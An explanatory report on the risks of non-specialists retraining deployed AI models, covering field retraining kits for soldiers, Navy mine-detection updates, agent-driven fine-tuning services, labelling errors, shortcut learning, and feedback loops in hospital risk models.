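# Risks of AI model retraining by non-specialist operators in the field

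## What local retraining is and who does it

Local retraining means changing a deployed AI model's learned behaviour where it is used, with data from that place. For example, a drone crew might teach its detection model a new camouflage pattern, or an office might adjust a language model with its own customer emails. The person making the change is often an operator, someone who uses the model in their work and has little or no training in machine learning. The vendor is the organisation that built, tested and supplied the model. Until recently, such changes usually needed engineers, but companies now sell tools that reduce the work to tagging objects in a video or typing a request in plain English.

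### Weights, training and tuning

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. For example, a hospital model might give each chest X-ray a pneumonia score between 0 and 1. The procedure calculates the score from the image's brightness values and the weights, so the same X-ray can get a different score if the weights change.

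Training sets the weights. A program feeds in an X-ray that already carries a tag ("pneumonia" or "clear"), compares the model's score with the tag, and nudges the weights in the direction that shrinks the error. For a single weight *w* the basic rule is

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the error (engineers call it the loss), ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error grows as *w* grows, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this across the whole dataset, often several times over. During ordinary use the weights stand still. The hospital's model computes on Friday with exactly the numbers it had on Monday, however many patients it scored in between and however many it got wrong. It improves only if somebody starts training again.

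Fine-tuning is that restart, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Suppose the hospital buys a portable scanner whose images are greyer. Staff could collect and label 500 of them, then resume training from the vendor's weights. Five hundred images would probably be too few to train a good model from nothing, but the vendor's model can already distinguish lung from rib. However, the rule above has no term for preserving what the model used to do well. Training adjusts the weights to fit only the new images, so accuracy on the old scanner may suffer.

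An adapter is a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. The common form is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). One layer of a model might be a grid *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes *W* and trains two thin grids, *B* (4,096 by 8) and *A* (8 by 4,096), and the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. Together, *B* and *A* contain 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as *W*. The hospital could keep the vendor's model and add one small adapter file for the portable scanner. That file can still have a large effect, because the product *BA* is a full 4,096-by-4,096 grid and can shift every entry of *W*.

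Vendors of language models also do safety tuning, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests and behave within set limits. A safety-tuned chatbot should decline a request for a nerve agent recipe, for example. A vendor may also put separate filters around the model, but the tendency to decline is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so later fine-tuning can weaken it.

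The usual reason for retraining is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. Latent AI, a company that sells software for running models on drones and other small devices, relays an example from a former Pentagon official who supported Project Maven, a US military AI programme. The official had a tagged dataset that suited deserts under a clear sky and high sun. A model trained on that dataset performs worse in a snowy landscape because the images are different, even though the model's weights have not changed.

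### Four kinds of local change

The mildest local change is to the decision threshold, which turns the score that many models produce into an action. If the X-ray model alerts a doctor at 0.5 and the ward lowers that to 0.3, the doctor is alerted to more of the true pneumonia cases but also gets more false alarms. The model's weights and learned behaviour stay the same, and anyone who wrote down the old threshold can restore it in seconds.

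Relabelling is harder to pin down, because people use the word for three different acts.

Local retraining can involve correcting tags. Mine-hunting models have to separate explosives from harmless objects such as fishing traps, and a sailor who finds a trap tagged as a mine can fix the tag. The correction changes the model only when someone retrains it on the corrected data, and any mistakes in the new tags then affect the weights too.

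Local retraining can also mean redefining a category. A ward might decide that "urgent" now includes every feverish patient over 80. Some of the old tags, though correct when they were applied, are wrong under the new definition. If staff add new examples without rechecking the old ones, the training data is inconsistent, and the model learns an unintended blend of the two definitions.

It can also mean giving an unchanged model a new use or name. A model that finds people in aerial video can use the same weights to look for earthquake survivors or enemy troops. The vendor's testing for the first use is weak evidence of how well the model will work in the second, where the terrain, the clothing and the consequences of a mistake all differ. Changing a model's use or name can also shift legal duties onto whoever makes the change.

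Training an adapter and full fine-tuning both change what the model computes, but full fine-tuning alters more of the model and is harder to undo. Removing a separate adapter restores the vendor's model exactly. Full fine-tuning overwrites the original weights, so restoring them requires a saved copy. Hardware often determines the choice. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) describes a tool from the model-sharing company that automatically switches to LoRA for models with more than 3 billion weights, to save memory. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists both methods for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B but only adapter training for Llama 4 Scout.

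When a user of the Hugging Face tool converts a tuned model to run on a local machine, the conversion merges the adapter into the main weights. An operator who receives the merged model has no separate adapter file to remove, and needs to get the original model from somewhere else to undo the tuning.

### Retraining kits for soldiers

The clearest example of retraining by non-specialists is the Bighorn AI Kit from Booz Allen, a US defence contractor. The company's *Warfighters Can Now Build AI on the Battlefield* describes the kit as a 40-pound case the size of carry-on luggage, containing graphics processors, storage and software. The kit needs no internet connection, and its users need no coding skills.

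A soldier starts by uploading video from a drone, a handheld camera or another sensor. The software can search the footage for objects or patterns, such as groups of weapons or people, and the soldier tags the ones that matter. The kit uses the tagged images as a training set to build a new detection model or update an existing one, which Booz Allen says takes under an hour. The soldier then loads the model onto a drone or sensor and gives it a new objective. The company's example is a drone that searches for weapons and has to handle a new camouflage pattern.

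That list goes from training the model to putting it on the drone, with no step in which the soldier tests it on footage kept out of training or checks that it still finds what the old model found. The product may well do some of this in the background, but the published steps don't mention it. The company's descriptions also differ. Booz Allen's *Accelerate Trusted Tech* describes automated labelling, and retraining and deployment "in minutes". The times need not conflict, since a short clip trains faster than a long one. The difference in labelling matters more, because if software proposes the tags and a hurried user accepts them, the user checks the training data less closely than the word "tag" suggests.

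Latent AI makes the broader claim that its systems empower "soldiers and non-ML experts to re-tune AI in the field", without connectivity or a machine-learning engineer present. Its example is an adversary who repaints a tank. The company says it builds the interfaces with technical guardrails, and tests and certifies the available options with customers before deployment. On this account, operators choose among options that have already been checked, which is more cautious than letting them retrain freely.

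Both descriptions are vendors' claims about their own products. Neither company gives an accuracy figure for a model that a soldier retrained, or an error rate for soldiers who tried. The descriptions do show that the products are on offer and that the sellers expect untrained people to use them. This is fairly new. In a report from no later than April 2024, Janes still described training at the tactical edge (close to the fighting) as "relatively non-existent".

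### Specialist retraining in Project AMMO

Latent AI supports its case for adaptable models with results from the US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations). In that project, however, specialists retrain the models, while sailors supply the sensor data and receive the updated versions. Unmanned underwater vehicles survey the seabed with sonar and cameras, and a model picks out objects that may be mines. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, signed agreements with five software companies for tools to monitor, retrain and redeploy these models. According to ExecutiveBiz, the developers who use the tools to build the models are Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai — AMMO* describes one of the tools as a way for developers to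 cluster data, spot new targets and retrain quickly.

Much of the delay that AMMO removed came from scheduling and had little to do with training. *Mean time to effect* (2026), published by Domino Data Lab, whose platform connects the other tools, reports that the Navy used to tie software updates to hardware maintenance, so a better model had to wait until the vehicle came back to the surface. The project separated the two schedules.

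The published time savings appear inconsistent. Domino Data Lab (2024) said that deploying a model now took two weeks instead of six months, and retraining one took two weeks instead of twelve. The company's 2026 article and its case study, *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, also start from six and twelve months but give six days as the new time for both. ExecutiveBiz reports a 97% cut in update time at a naval exercise in autumn 2023. A Latent AI case study gives 97% in one place and "18x" in another.

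| Before and after | Cut in time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Six months to two weeks | 92% | 13-fold |
| Six months to six days | 97% | 30-fold |
| Twelve months to two weeks | 96% | 26-fold |
| Twelve months to six days | 98% | 61-fold |

Most of the spread comes from mixing two starting points with two end points. The 97% figure fits a fall from six months to six days, and Verdict, citing a Defense Innovation Unit blog post, also gives six months to "just a few days". The 18-fold figure fits no row, since starting from six months it would mean about ten days, a cut of 94%. It is unclear why Domino gave two weeks in June 2024 if the exercise the previous autumn had already reached six days. A reasonable reading is that work that took six months to a year now takes one or two weeks. The numbers come from the vendors and the office that hired them, and they measure speed, not how many more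 mines the updated models find.

The Navy has continued to fund this work. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) covered one award. Stone's *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Reuters, 1 May 2026) reported that the Navy had awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million the week before. The immediate purpose was to find Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, said that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week rather than a year. That is a sales projection, though it is in line with the company's earlier figures.

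### Fine-tuning by plain-language request

Outside the armed forces, much of the change has come through coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. In Hugging Face's December 2025 demonstration, the user types one sentence asking Anthropic's Claude to fine-tune a named model on a named dataset. The agent checks the data format, picks the hardware, writes the training script and shows the estimated time and cost, in this case about 20 minutes and 30 cents. Once the user approves, it submits the job to rented processors and reports progress. The example model is tiny, with 0.6 billion weights. Hugging Face's article gives an upper limit of 70 billion in one place but says in another that the tool is unsuitable for models of 7 billion or more, so the lower figure is safer for planning.

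The checks in this workflow cover only the format of the data, such as whether a column is missing or misnamed. Hugging Face also correctly tells users that loss falls steadily in a healthy run, but loss here measures how well the model fits the examples it received, so it can fall just as smoothly when those examples are wrong. An engineer knows this, but someone who sees the process only through a chat window may take falling loss as proof that the model is getting better at the job.

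AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI launches AI agent experience for model customization* (2026) announced a similar service from Amazon's cloud division in May 2026, aimed at developers. The current product does more, according to AWS's *Model customization on Amazon SageMaker AI*. The customer describes a task in plain language and sets targets for quality, speed and cost. An agent builds a test from the customer's own data, tags records automatically and sends the uncertain ones to the customer's experts. It tries the cheapest fix first, often a better prompt, and fine-tunes only if that isn't enough. A person must approve steps that cost money. Customers can also customize a model without code by choosing the model, clicking "Customize with UI", picking a technique and selecting a dataset.

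On paper this is a more careful sequence than the one Booz Allen publishes, because a test exists before training starts. Its value depends on the customer's data, since the test and the training examples can omit the same cases. The system also scores live requests after deployment and adds those that miss the target to the next round of training, so the cycle can continue long after the person who set it up has stopped monitoring it closely.

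GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, is one named user. It tuned Amazon's Nova 2 Lite in two stages on its own private code because off-the-shelf models did not handle that code well enough. By the company's figures, the tuned model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more general model, by 20 percentage points on one coding measure and 16 on another. The account comes from a senior director of design solutions, so this was a technical team, and the other customers AWS quotes are mostly data engineers, research directors and founders. There is less public evidence about hospitals. AWS says that healthcare teams tune models on its service, citing control over where data is stored and eligibility under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, but it names no hospital. Although the tools would let a ward clerk start a tuning job, the documented users have much more training.

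### Which tuning services remain

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never run a tuning job, and on 2 July it shut out those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs. Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. The GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 versions on its current retirement list are due to be retired on 14 January 2027.

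Other large providers do offer fine-tuning. Google made it generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026 (Google Cloud, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, 2026). As of May 2026, Microsoft offered tuning of some GPT-4.1 models on its Foundry platform, along with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In February 2026, Microsoft's Foundry blog had announced that current customers could continue training the older GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and put the number of organisations using tuned versions in the hundreds (davevoutila, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026). The AWS agent can compare open-weight models with closed ones such as Claude or GPT, but it can fine-tune only the open-weight models.

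When a provider hosts both the model and the tuning, it can refuse a dataset, inspect the result or end the service, as OpenAI is doing. But a customer who tunes an open-weight model can keep the weights and run them anywhere, and no outside party can then stop further changes.

### The case for retraining on the spot

The best argument for letting operators retrain a model is that a frozen one keeps making the same mistakes after conditions change, and the people working with it may be the first to notice. Alex Campbell, the Navy's lead at the Defense Innovation Unit, observed in a remark quoted by Latent AI that the seabed of the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii, and that adversaries keep changing their tactics. Booz Allen argues that a model for spotting a particular type of weapon will fail once the enemy changes its camouflage. That is a seller's claim, and a robust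 model might only become less accurate. Still, an opponent who learns what the model misses has every reason to exploit it and can repaint equipment in an afternoon, which makes even a six-day update cycle slow.

Updates may also fail to reach a unit in the field. Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* reports that connectivity in and around the battlefield is minimal or absent, and that the problem is most acute in the Pacific, where the US command's second-largest data centre is 9,000 miles from its headquarters. A unit that has lost its link cannot send footage to a laboratory or receive a new model from one. It can keep using the old model, stop using it, or change it with the resources it has.

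The strength of the case for retraining by the operator depends on the setting. Where communication links hold, AMMO is evidence that much of the old delay came from maintenance schedules and slow handovers, which an organisation can fix while specialists stay in charge of the training. In the Pacific pilot that Defense One describes, the designers assume that connectivity will last until a conflict begins, and they want the system to learn continuously until then. The case for retraining by the operator is strongest after that point, when the link is gone and the enemy is adapting. But that is also when a soldier has the least time to test a new model and nobody to ask about it. Latent AI itself quotes a warning from Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan, writing for the think tank CSIS, that without validation against real conflict a force may simply make bad decisions faster.

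Offices and hospitals retrain models for more ordinary reasons, since they seldom face an enemy who repaints things or jams the network. A smaller model tuned to one task can be much cheaper to run (AWS cites a ninefold saving per query at Stratasys, a maker of 3D printers), sensitive records can stay in storage the organisation controls, and a general model may handle local codes or local patients badly. Depending on a vendor is a risk here too, since a company that built its work around a tuned GPT-4o model has until mid-January to replace it. These benefits are real, but an office can usually wait a week for someone to test the change, so skipping the test is harder to justify.

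## Errors in labels and data collected by operators

Before an operator can retrain a model, someone has to collect and label examples. Suppose a reconnaissance unit wants its drone's vehicle detector to recognise a missile launcher that the vendor's training data did not include. A soldier films one on a gravel track for a minute, labels it in every frame and starts training. The dataset can be poor even if every label is correct, because every frame shows the same launcher on the same track.

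### Many frames of one scene

A minute of video at 30 frames per second contains 1,800 images, but they all show the same launcher on the same track in the same light, so they hold far less information than 1,800 separate photographs would. The repetition also makes a quick test misleading. If the software sets aside every tenth frame for testing, nearly every test frame closely matches a training frame, and the model can score well just by recognising the scene. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that models memorise near-identical images as well as exact copies.

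Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, show how much a detector's test results can drop when the training and test images no longer come from the same recording sessions. They used 2,898 thermal images from drones, which appear to come from 39 sessions. In the published split, every session has frames in both the training and test sets, and a small detector found 32.7% of the people. When Venkat and Anjali kept whole sessions out of training, it found 12.3%, with somewhat more false alarms. They call the comparison exploratory because they inferred the sessions from frame identifiers and had chosen one setting using images that later served as test data, so the gap is not a clean measure of duplication alone.

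Professional dataset builders also make the mistake of including the same data in both the training and test sets. In one repackaged version of HERIDAL, a set of aerial images for mountain search, Venkat and Anjali found that 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) warns that a drone-signal detector advertised at 99% accuracy may perform near chance in a new environment if pieces of the same radio recordings were used for both training and testing.

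### Too few look-alikes

The soldier's clip also lacks trucks. A detector learns whatever separates the tagged objects from everything else in the training data. If everything else is empty track, being a large vehicle is enough to identify a launcher, so the model will probably flag trucks as launchers.

Collecting look-alikes takes time. Angelides (2019) describes a classifier that used 90,963 hand-tagged examples to distinguish cars from similar objects such as boats and trailers. At ten seconds each, the tagging took more than 250 hours. Fine-tuning an existing model needs fewer examples, but at that pace a person can tag only 360 an hour.

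Operators may also collect training images in proportions that differ from those in the field. Suppose half the training images show launchers, but only one in a thousand vehicles seen on patrol is a launcher. A detector that finds 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles looks good on a balanced test, but on patrol it flags about 50 harmless vehicles for every launcher that passes.

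Venkat and Anjali report that Manzini and Murphy ran a person detector over 18,759 video frames from the search for a missing woman, Patricia Wu-Murad. On the HERIDAL dataset, the detector had found 84% of the people, and 79% of its detections were correct. In the search footage, it missed members of the search team, marked bushes, rocks and branches as people, and produced no useful lead.

### Shortcut learning

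Suppose the soldier now adds footage of trucks on the tarmac at base. All the launchers stand on gravel and all the trucks on tarmac, so the surface predicts the tag perfectly. Training adjusts the model to reduce its error, so it may learn to detect gravel instead of launchers. This is shortcut learning, which *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines as a model relying on an accessible cue that does not represent the intended relation, and failing when that cue disappears or reverses.

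Military radar is a well-studied example. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews experiments on MSTAR, a collection of vehicle images that US defence agencies released in the late 1990s. One classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when researchers removed the background, and to 27% when they hid the vehicle instead. The model had not been trained on blank backgrounds, which may explain part of the drop. But another network, trained only on backgrounds, identified the right vehicle more than 40% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing among the ten vehicle classes.

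Training data can mislead a model even when the labels are correct. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) trained a model on real chest X-rays with their original disease labels, but selected the images so that disease class always matched the way the X-ray had been taken. Loss fell normally during training, and the model was 97.9% accurate on validation images with the same pairing, but accuracy fell to about 40% on test images that broke it. The pairing was artificial and perfect, so ordinary hospital data would probably produce a weaker effect. Still, a ward could create a similar pairing by taking its pneumonia examples from a portable scanner, used on patients too ill to move, and its examples without pneumonia from a fixed one.

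Models can learn shortcuts from signs of treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a visible drain predicts the diagnosis, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes this as a typical shortcut in X-ray models. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) found that a classifier was over-confident about collapsed lung when a drain was visible and under-confident when it was not, although the patients without a drain are the ones who still need the diagnosis.

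Wildlife cameras provide the closest parallel to retraining at one site, since each camera photographs the same background for months. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) fine-tuned a general species model on all the labeled images a camera had gathered so far, then tested it on images from the next period. The tuned model consistently did much worse than the original, even though the camera had not moved. This test used a simple tuning method, and the paper also tries a more careful one, but the result shows that more local data does not always help.

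Variety in the training data can weaken a shortcut. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cites a project in Gabon that planned for new sites from the start and reached 90% accuracy on 23,868 images from 227 separate camera stations. The soldier could film launchers and trucks on both surfaces at different times of day, and also film the empty track. *Scout* (2026) uses such empty frames. Its user supplies a location and pictures of the empty site, and the system places images of animals on them, so every tag is known in advance. However, it relies on a large cloud model, which a unit without a connection could not reach.

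### Missing tags and vague categories

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) measured labeling errors in four widely used image sets. COCO and Pascal VOC show everyday scenes, while KITTI and Cityscapes show streets. Several people searched each image for objects, and at least 11 then judged what each object was. Experts checked 500 or 600 images per set for unlabeled objects, and a separate sample for wrong classes.

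| Image set | Objects missing, original tags | Objects missing, new tags | Wrong class, original tags | Wrong class, new tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% | 3.4% | 3.5% |

Taggers overlooked objects far more often than they misnamed them. Detector training treats an untagged launcher as background, so the model learns to ignore it.

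KITTI's high figure partly reflects different definitions, since the experts counted objects in areas that the original dataset had marked as "don't care". *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) estimated that KITTI's original labels missed between 42 and 683 pedestrians, depending on how small or doubtful a pedestrian could be and still count. Two soldiers who have not agreed whether to label a half-hidden launcher will produce the same kind of inconsistency.

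Detectors learn the labeling conventions in their training data. One trained on KITTI's original labels scored 78.5 out of 100 against those labels but only 27.3 against a more complete set. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, scored 29.2 against the original labels and 39.4 against the more complete set. Some of its apparent false alarms under the original labels were probably real objects that nobody had labeled.

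There was disagreement even where experts thought an object's class was clearly right. The other taggers' combined probability for that class averaged only 0.74 on COCO and KITTI, and 0.84 on Pascal VOC.

### Tags that the model suggested

Automated labelling of the kind Booz Allen advertises saves time, but it changes which errors get past a person's check. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company emissions tables. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they needed to understand the tagging rules to spot.

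Telling a launcher from a truck with a long load is closer to the rule-based task, though a trained soldier should know vehicles better than an online worker knows emissions accounting. Bonus payments did not improve accuracy in the experiment. Participants sceptical of AI made fewer mistakes, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Participants rejected fewer suggestions when they had to enter the right value after each rejection.

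AI suggestions can mislead even experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI suggestions. The suggestions improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after seeing the AI's answer. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

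The influence of model suggestions on labelers varies. Penquitt and colleagues compared labelers who saw a proposed class with others who did not. Seeing the proposal raised the probability that labelers chose that class by about 17 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO, but there was no such bias in KITTI. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) found that people in a video experiment accepted 24.2% of the model's suggested segments unchanged, edited the rest and deleted none. People may therefore find it especially hard to get rid of a suggestion that should not exist at all.

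A related problem arises when the tags come from records of decisions that the model has already influenced.

### How one-sided errors move the cut-off

The effect of wrong tags depends heavily on their direction. Let *p* be the true probability that a vehicle with a given appearance is a launcher. Suppose taggers mark a share *a* of the other vehicles as launchers, and a share *b* of the launchers as something else. A vehicle can then receive the tag "launcher" in two ways. It is a launcher and the tagger gets it right, with probability (1 − *b*)*p*, or it is something else and the tagger gets it wrong, with probability *a*(1 − *p*). Adding these gives the probability that the model learns:

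*q* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

*Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (2020) notes the same straight-line relation between the true and the noisy probability.

Soldiers who fear missing a launcher may tag doubtful trucks as launchers. If *a* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.05, the formula becomes *q* = 0.30 + 0.65*p*. A detector set to alert at *q* = 0.5 will then flag any vehicle whose true probability of being a launcher is above (0.5 − 0.30) / 0.65, or about 0.31, although the operator still sees a cut-off of 0.5 on the screen. A vehicle with a true probability of 0.31 is more than twice as likely to be a truck as a launcher. One with a true probability of 0.40 gets a score of 0.56 and triggers an alert, though with correct tags it would not.

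Errors do less damage when they are equally common in both directions. If *a* and *b* are both 0.20, then *q* = 0.20 + 0.60*p*, and a score of 0.5 still corresponds to a true probability of 0.5. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that such random errors preserve the expected ordering of candidate models, so learning can still work. However, the scores now range only from 0.20 to 0.80, and the model needs more examples to tell the vehicles apart.

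One-sided errors have a simple remedy in theory. As long as *a* + *b* is below 1, a higher *p* always gives a higher *q*, so the errors don't change the ranking of vehicles. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) notes that the only remaining difficulty is finding the right cut-off. *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (2019) uses (1 + *a* − *b*) / 2, which is 0.625 here. The operator could raise the cut-off to that value without retraining.

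To do so, the operator needs to know *a* and *b*. An expert could estimate *a* to within about nine percentage points by rechecking 100 randomly chosen trucks, if the true value is 0.30, but an isolated unit may have no such expert.

The correction also depends on a condition about how wrong tags are distributed. *Binary classification with corrupted labels* (2021) states that the error rate may differ between positives and negatives but not from one example to another. In practice, mistakes concentrate on trucks that look like launchers. Suppose soldiers mark 60% of tanker trucks as launchers but never make that mistake with vans, while *b* stays at 0.05. A tanker then scores at least 0.60 even when its true probability of being a launcher is zero. The right cut-off would be 0.775 for tankers and 0.475 for vans, so no single value works for both. Honest caution is enough to cause these errors,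 even if no enemy plants false examples.

### Hawk

Carnegie Mellon University's Hawk shows how a person might guide retraining remotely over a very slow link. *Low-Bandwidth Self-Improving Transmission of Rare Training Data* (George, Turki and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, which was designed for drones and other probes that look for something rare and new. A 4K camera produces about 30 megabits of video per second. At 12 kilobits per second, the slowest link tested, a probe can send only 1/2,500 of that video.

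Hawk starts with a weak model trained on a few examples. The probe cuts each frame into small tiles, the model scores them, and a person confirms or rejects the most promising ones. After enough confirmed finds, Hawk trains a better model, either on the probe or in the cloud, and starts using it while the mission continues. Hawk can also re-examine tiles that an earlier model discarded.

*New Paper* (Blakley, 2023) reports that seven probes on 12-kilobit links found, at best, 87% of the targets that a system would have found if all the data had been transmitted and tagged. That system could also miss targets.

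*Edge-Based Live Learning for Robot Survival* (Sturzinger, Harkes and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed timeline, this time with a fast network, so that the speed of human tagging was the limit. In one test, models searched aerial images for roundabouts, and the initial model had been trained on 20 of them. Each model's score was the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The score rose from 0.20 to 0.29 after 146 seconds and 0.45 after 388 seconds, and finished at 0.62. Seven simulated scouts processed 252,225 tiles and sent 4,117 (1.6%) for tagging, which contained 272 of the 336 roundabouts.

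The same work makes a case for learning during a mission. If threats arrive at an average rate *α*, the model detects a share *β* of them, and each undetected threat destroys the robot with probability *γ*, the chance of surviving to time *t* is

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*α*(1 − *β*)*γt*)

If a robot faces ten threats an hour and each missed threat has a 5% chance of being fatal (*γ* = 0.05), raising the probability of detecting a threat, *β*, from 0.2 to 0.7 increases its chance of surviving an hour from 67% to 86%. This assumes that the robot can neutralise every threat it detects. In simulations with limited countermeasures, false alarms used up the supply. When each missed threat had a 10% chance of being fatal, missions with 20,000 countermeasures or fewer had almost no chance of success.

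These results are weak evidence of how an untrained person would perform. Blakley summarises a paper that describes the human's mental workload as low in a military use of Hawk. In the experiments by Sturzinger and colleagues, however, a program took the human's place and returned the correct tag after one second. Tagging 4,117 tiles takes 69 minutes at that speed, but more than 11 hours at the ten seconds per tile that Angelides assumed.

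Perfect tags also matter more here than one might expect from the small number of tiles. Of the 4,117 tiles, 3,845 showed no roundabout. If a person wrongly confirmed 1% of those, the training set would gain 38 false roundabouts alongside the 272 real ones. At 5%, it would gain 192, and about two in five tiles tagged as roundabouts would be wrong. The true error rate could be even higher, because Hawk sends the tiles that look most like the target.

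### Checking the tags

The simplest check is to have two people label the same images separately and discuss the differences. If each mislabels 30% of trucks as launchers, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only 9% of trucks. They will disagree on another 42%, which somebody then has to settle. But if both were taught the same wrong rule, they will make the same mistakes, and comparing their labels will reveal few of them.

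In the study by Penquitt and colleagues, repeated searches and new boxes cut the share of missing objects by half or more, but having at least 11 people judge each object did not measurably reduce classification errors. A second soldier may therefore be most useful for spotting launchers that the first overlooked. Both soldiers should work without seeing the model's suggestions, because agreement among people who have seen the same suggested label can overstate quality, as Beck and colleagues point out.

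Software can also look for suspect tags by comparing them with a detector's predictions. Penquitt and colleagues tested this and found that methods that had done well on artificial errors did poorly on real ones. Reviewing every detection in COCO that had no matching tag would uncover 98% of the errors, but only about 2% of the items reviewed would be actual errors. Ranking those detections by the detector's confidence worked better. At the best setting, 38% of the flagged items were actual errors, and the list covered 51% of all errors. ObjectLab, a method designed to find label errors, covered only 28%.

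The soldier would probably do worse, because these detectors had been trained on many examples of cars and people, whereas there may be no existing model that recognizes the new launcher. A model retrained on the soldier's tags could be used to check them, but it would tend to repeat any mistake the soldier made consistently.

In active selection, the approach behind Hawk, software chooses which examples a person should tag. This saves a great deal of work when targets are rare, but it needs initial examples. In *Learning Rare Category Classifiers on a Tight Labeling Budget*, Mullapudi, Poms and colleagues object that earlier methods assume a modest set of tagged examples, which is often missing for a rare category. *Large-Scale Live Active Learning* criticizes researchers for usually testing such methods on data whose tags they already know. Sturzinger and colleagues tested on data of this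 kind.

The model's errors also affect which tiles a person sees. If the model gives a low score to a launcher under an unfamiliar net, the person may never see it to correct the mistake. Hawk returns to discarded tiles, but this helps only if a later model scores them higher. Adding some randomly chosen tiles would give every target a chance to appear, but in the roundabout test a person would have had to look at about 750 random tiles to see one roundabout.

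## Retraining on outcomes the model has already influenced

Retraining on accurate records can still introduce errors if the old model affected the recorded outcomes. Suppose a hospital model predicts that a patient will deteriorate. A nurse sees the alert, a doctor starts treatment early, and the patient recovers. The record pairs the vital signs of a very sick patient with a good outcome. If the hospital retrains the model on many such records, the model learns to underestimate the danger of those vital signs.

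### A hundred flagged patients

Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat them all and prevent half of the deteriorations, so the records show only 20. A model retrained on those records estimates a 20% risk for similar patients. If the alert threshold is 30%, it no longer flags them. If staff don't notice the danger themselves, 40 of the next 100 such patients will deteriorate instead of 20.

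The new score is correct in the sense that patients like these deteriorate 20% of the time when an alert leads to treatment. But a doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know the risk without treatment, which is still 40%.

If the hospital retrains again on only its newest records, those records will come from patients who had no alert. The model will learn the 40% risk and start flagging patients again, and the next retraining will turn the alerts back off.

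The original model would also have looked faulty, because it predicted 40 deteriorations and only 20 occurred. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) warned in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the more effective a model and the treatment it prompts, the faster the model appears to degrade, and that refitting it may be the wrong response. An operator who sees only the falling accuracy could easily refit a model that was working well.

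### Simulations with hospital records

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this feedback loop with records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. To study retraining, they divided one hospital's intensive-care records into ten consecutive periods, trained a model on one period to predict deaths, and applied it to the next. They then changed some of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if the model's alerts had saved those patients, and retrained the model on the altered data.

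Specificity is the share of survivors for whom the model correctly raises no alert. Even when alerts prevented 5% of correctly predicted deaths, one round of retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.60 when the model had no influence, 0.48 when alerts prevented 5% of correctly predicted deaths, and 0.41 when they prevented half.

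Retraining led to more false alarms because the researchers reset the threshold after each round to keep catching 90% of deaths. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, so a ward that kept the same threshold would probably miss more patients instead.

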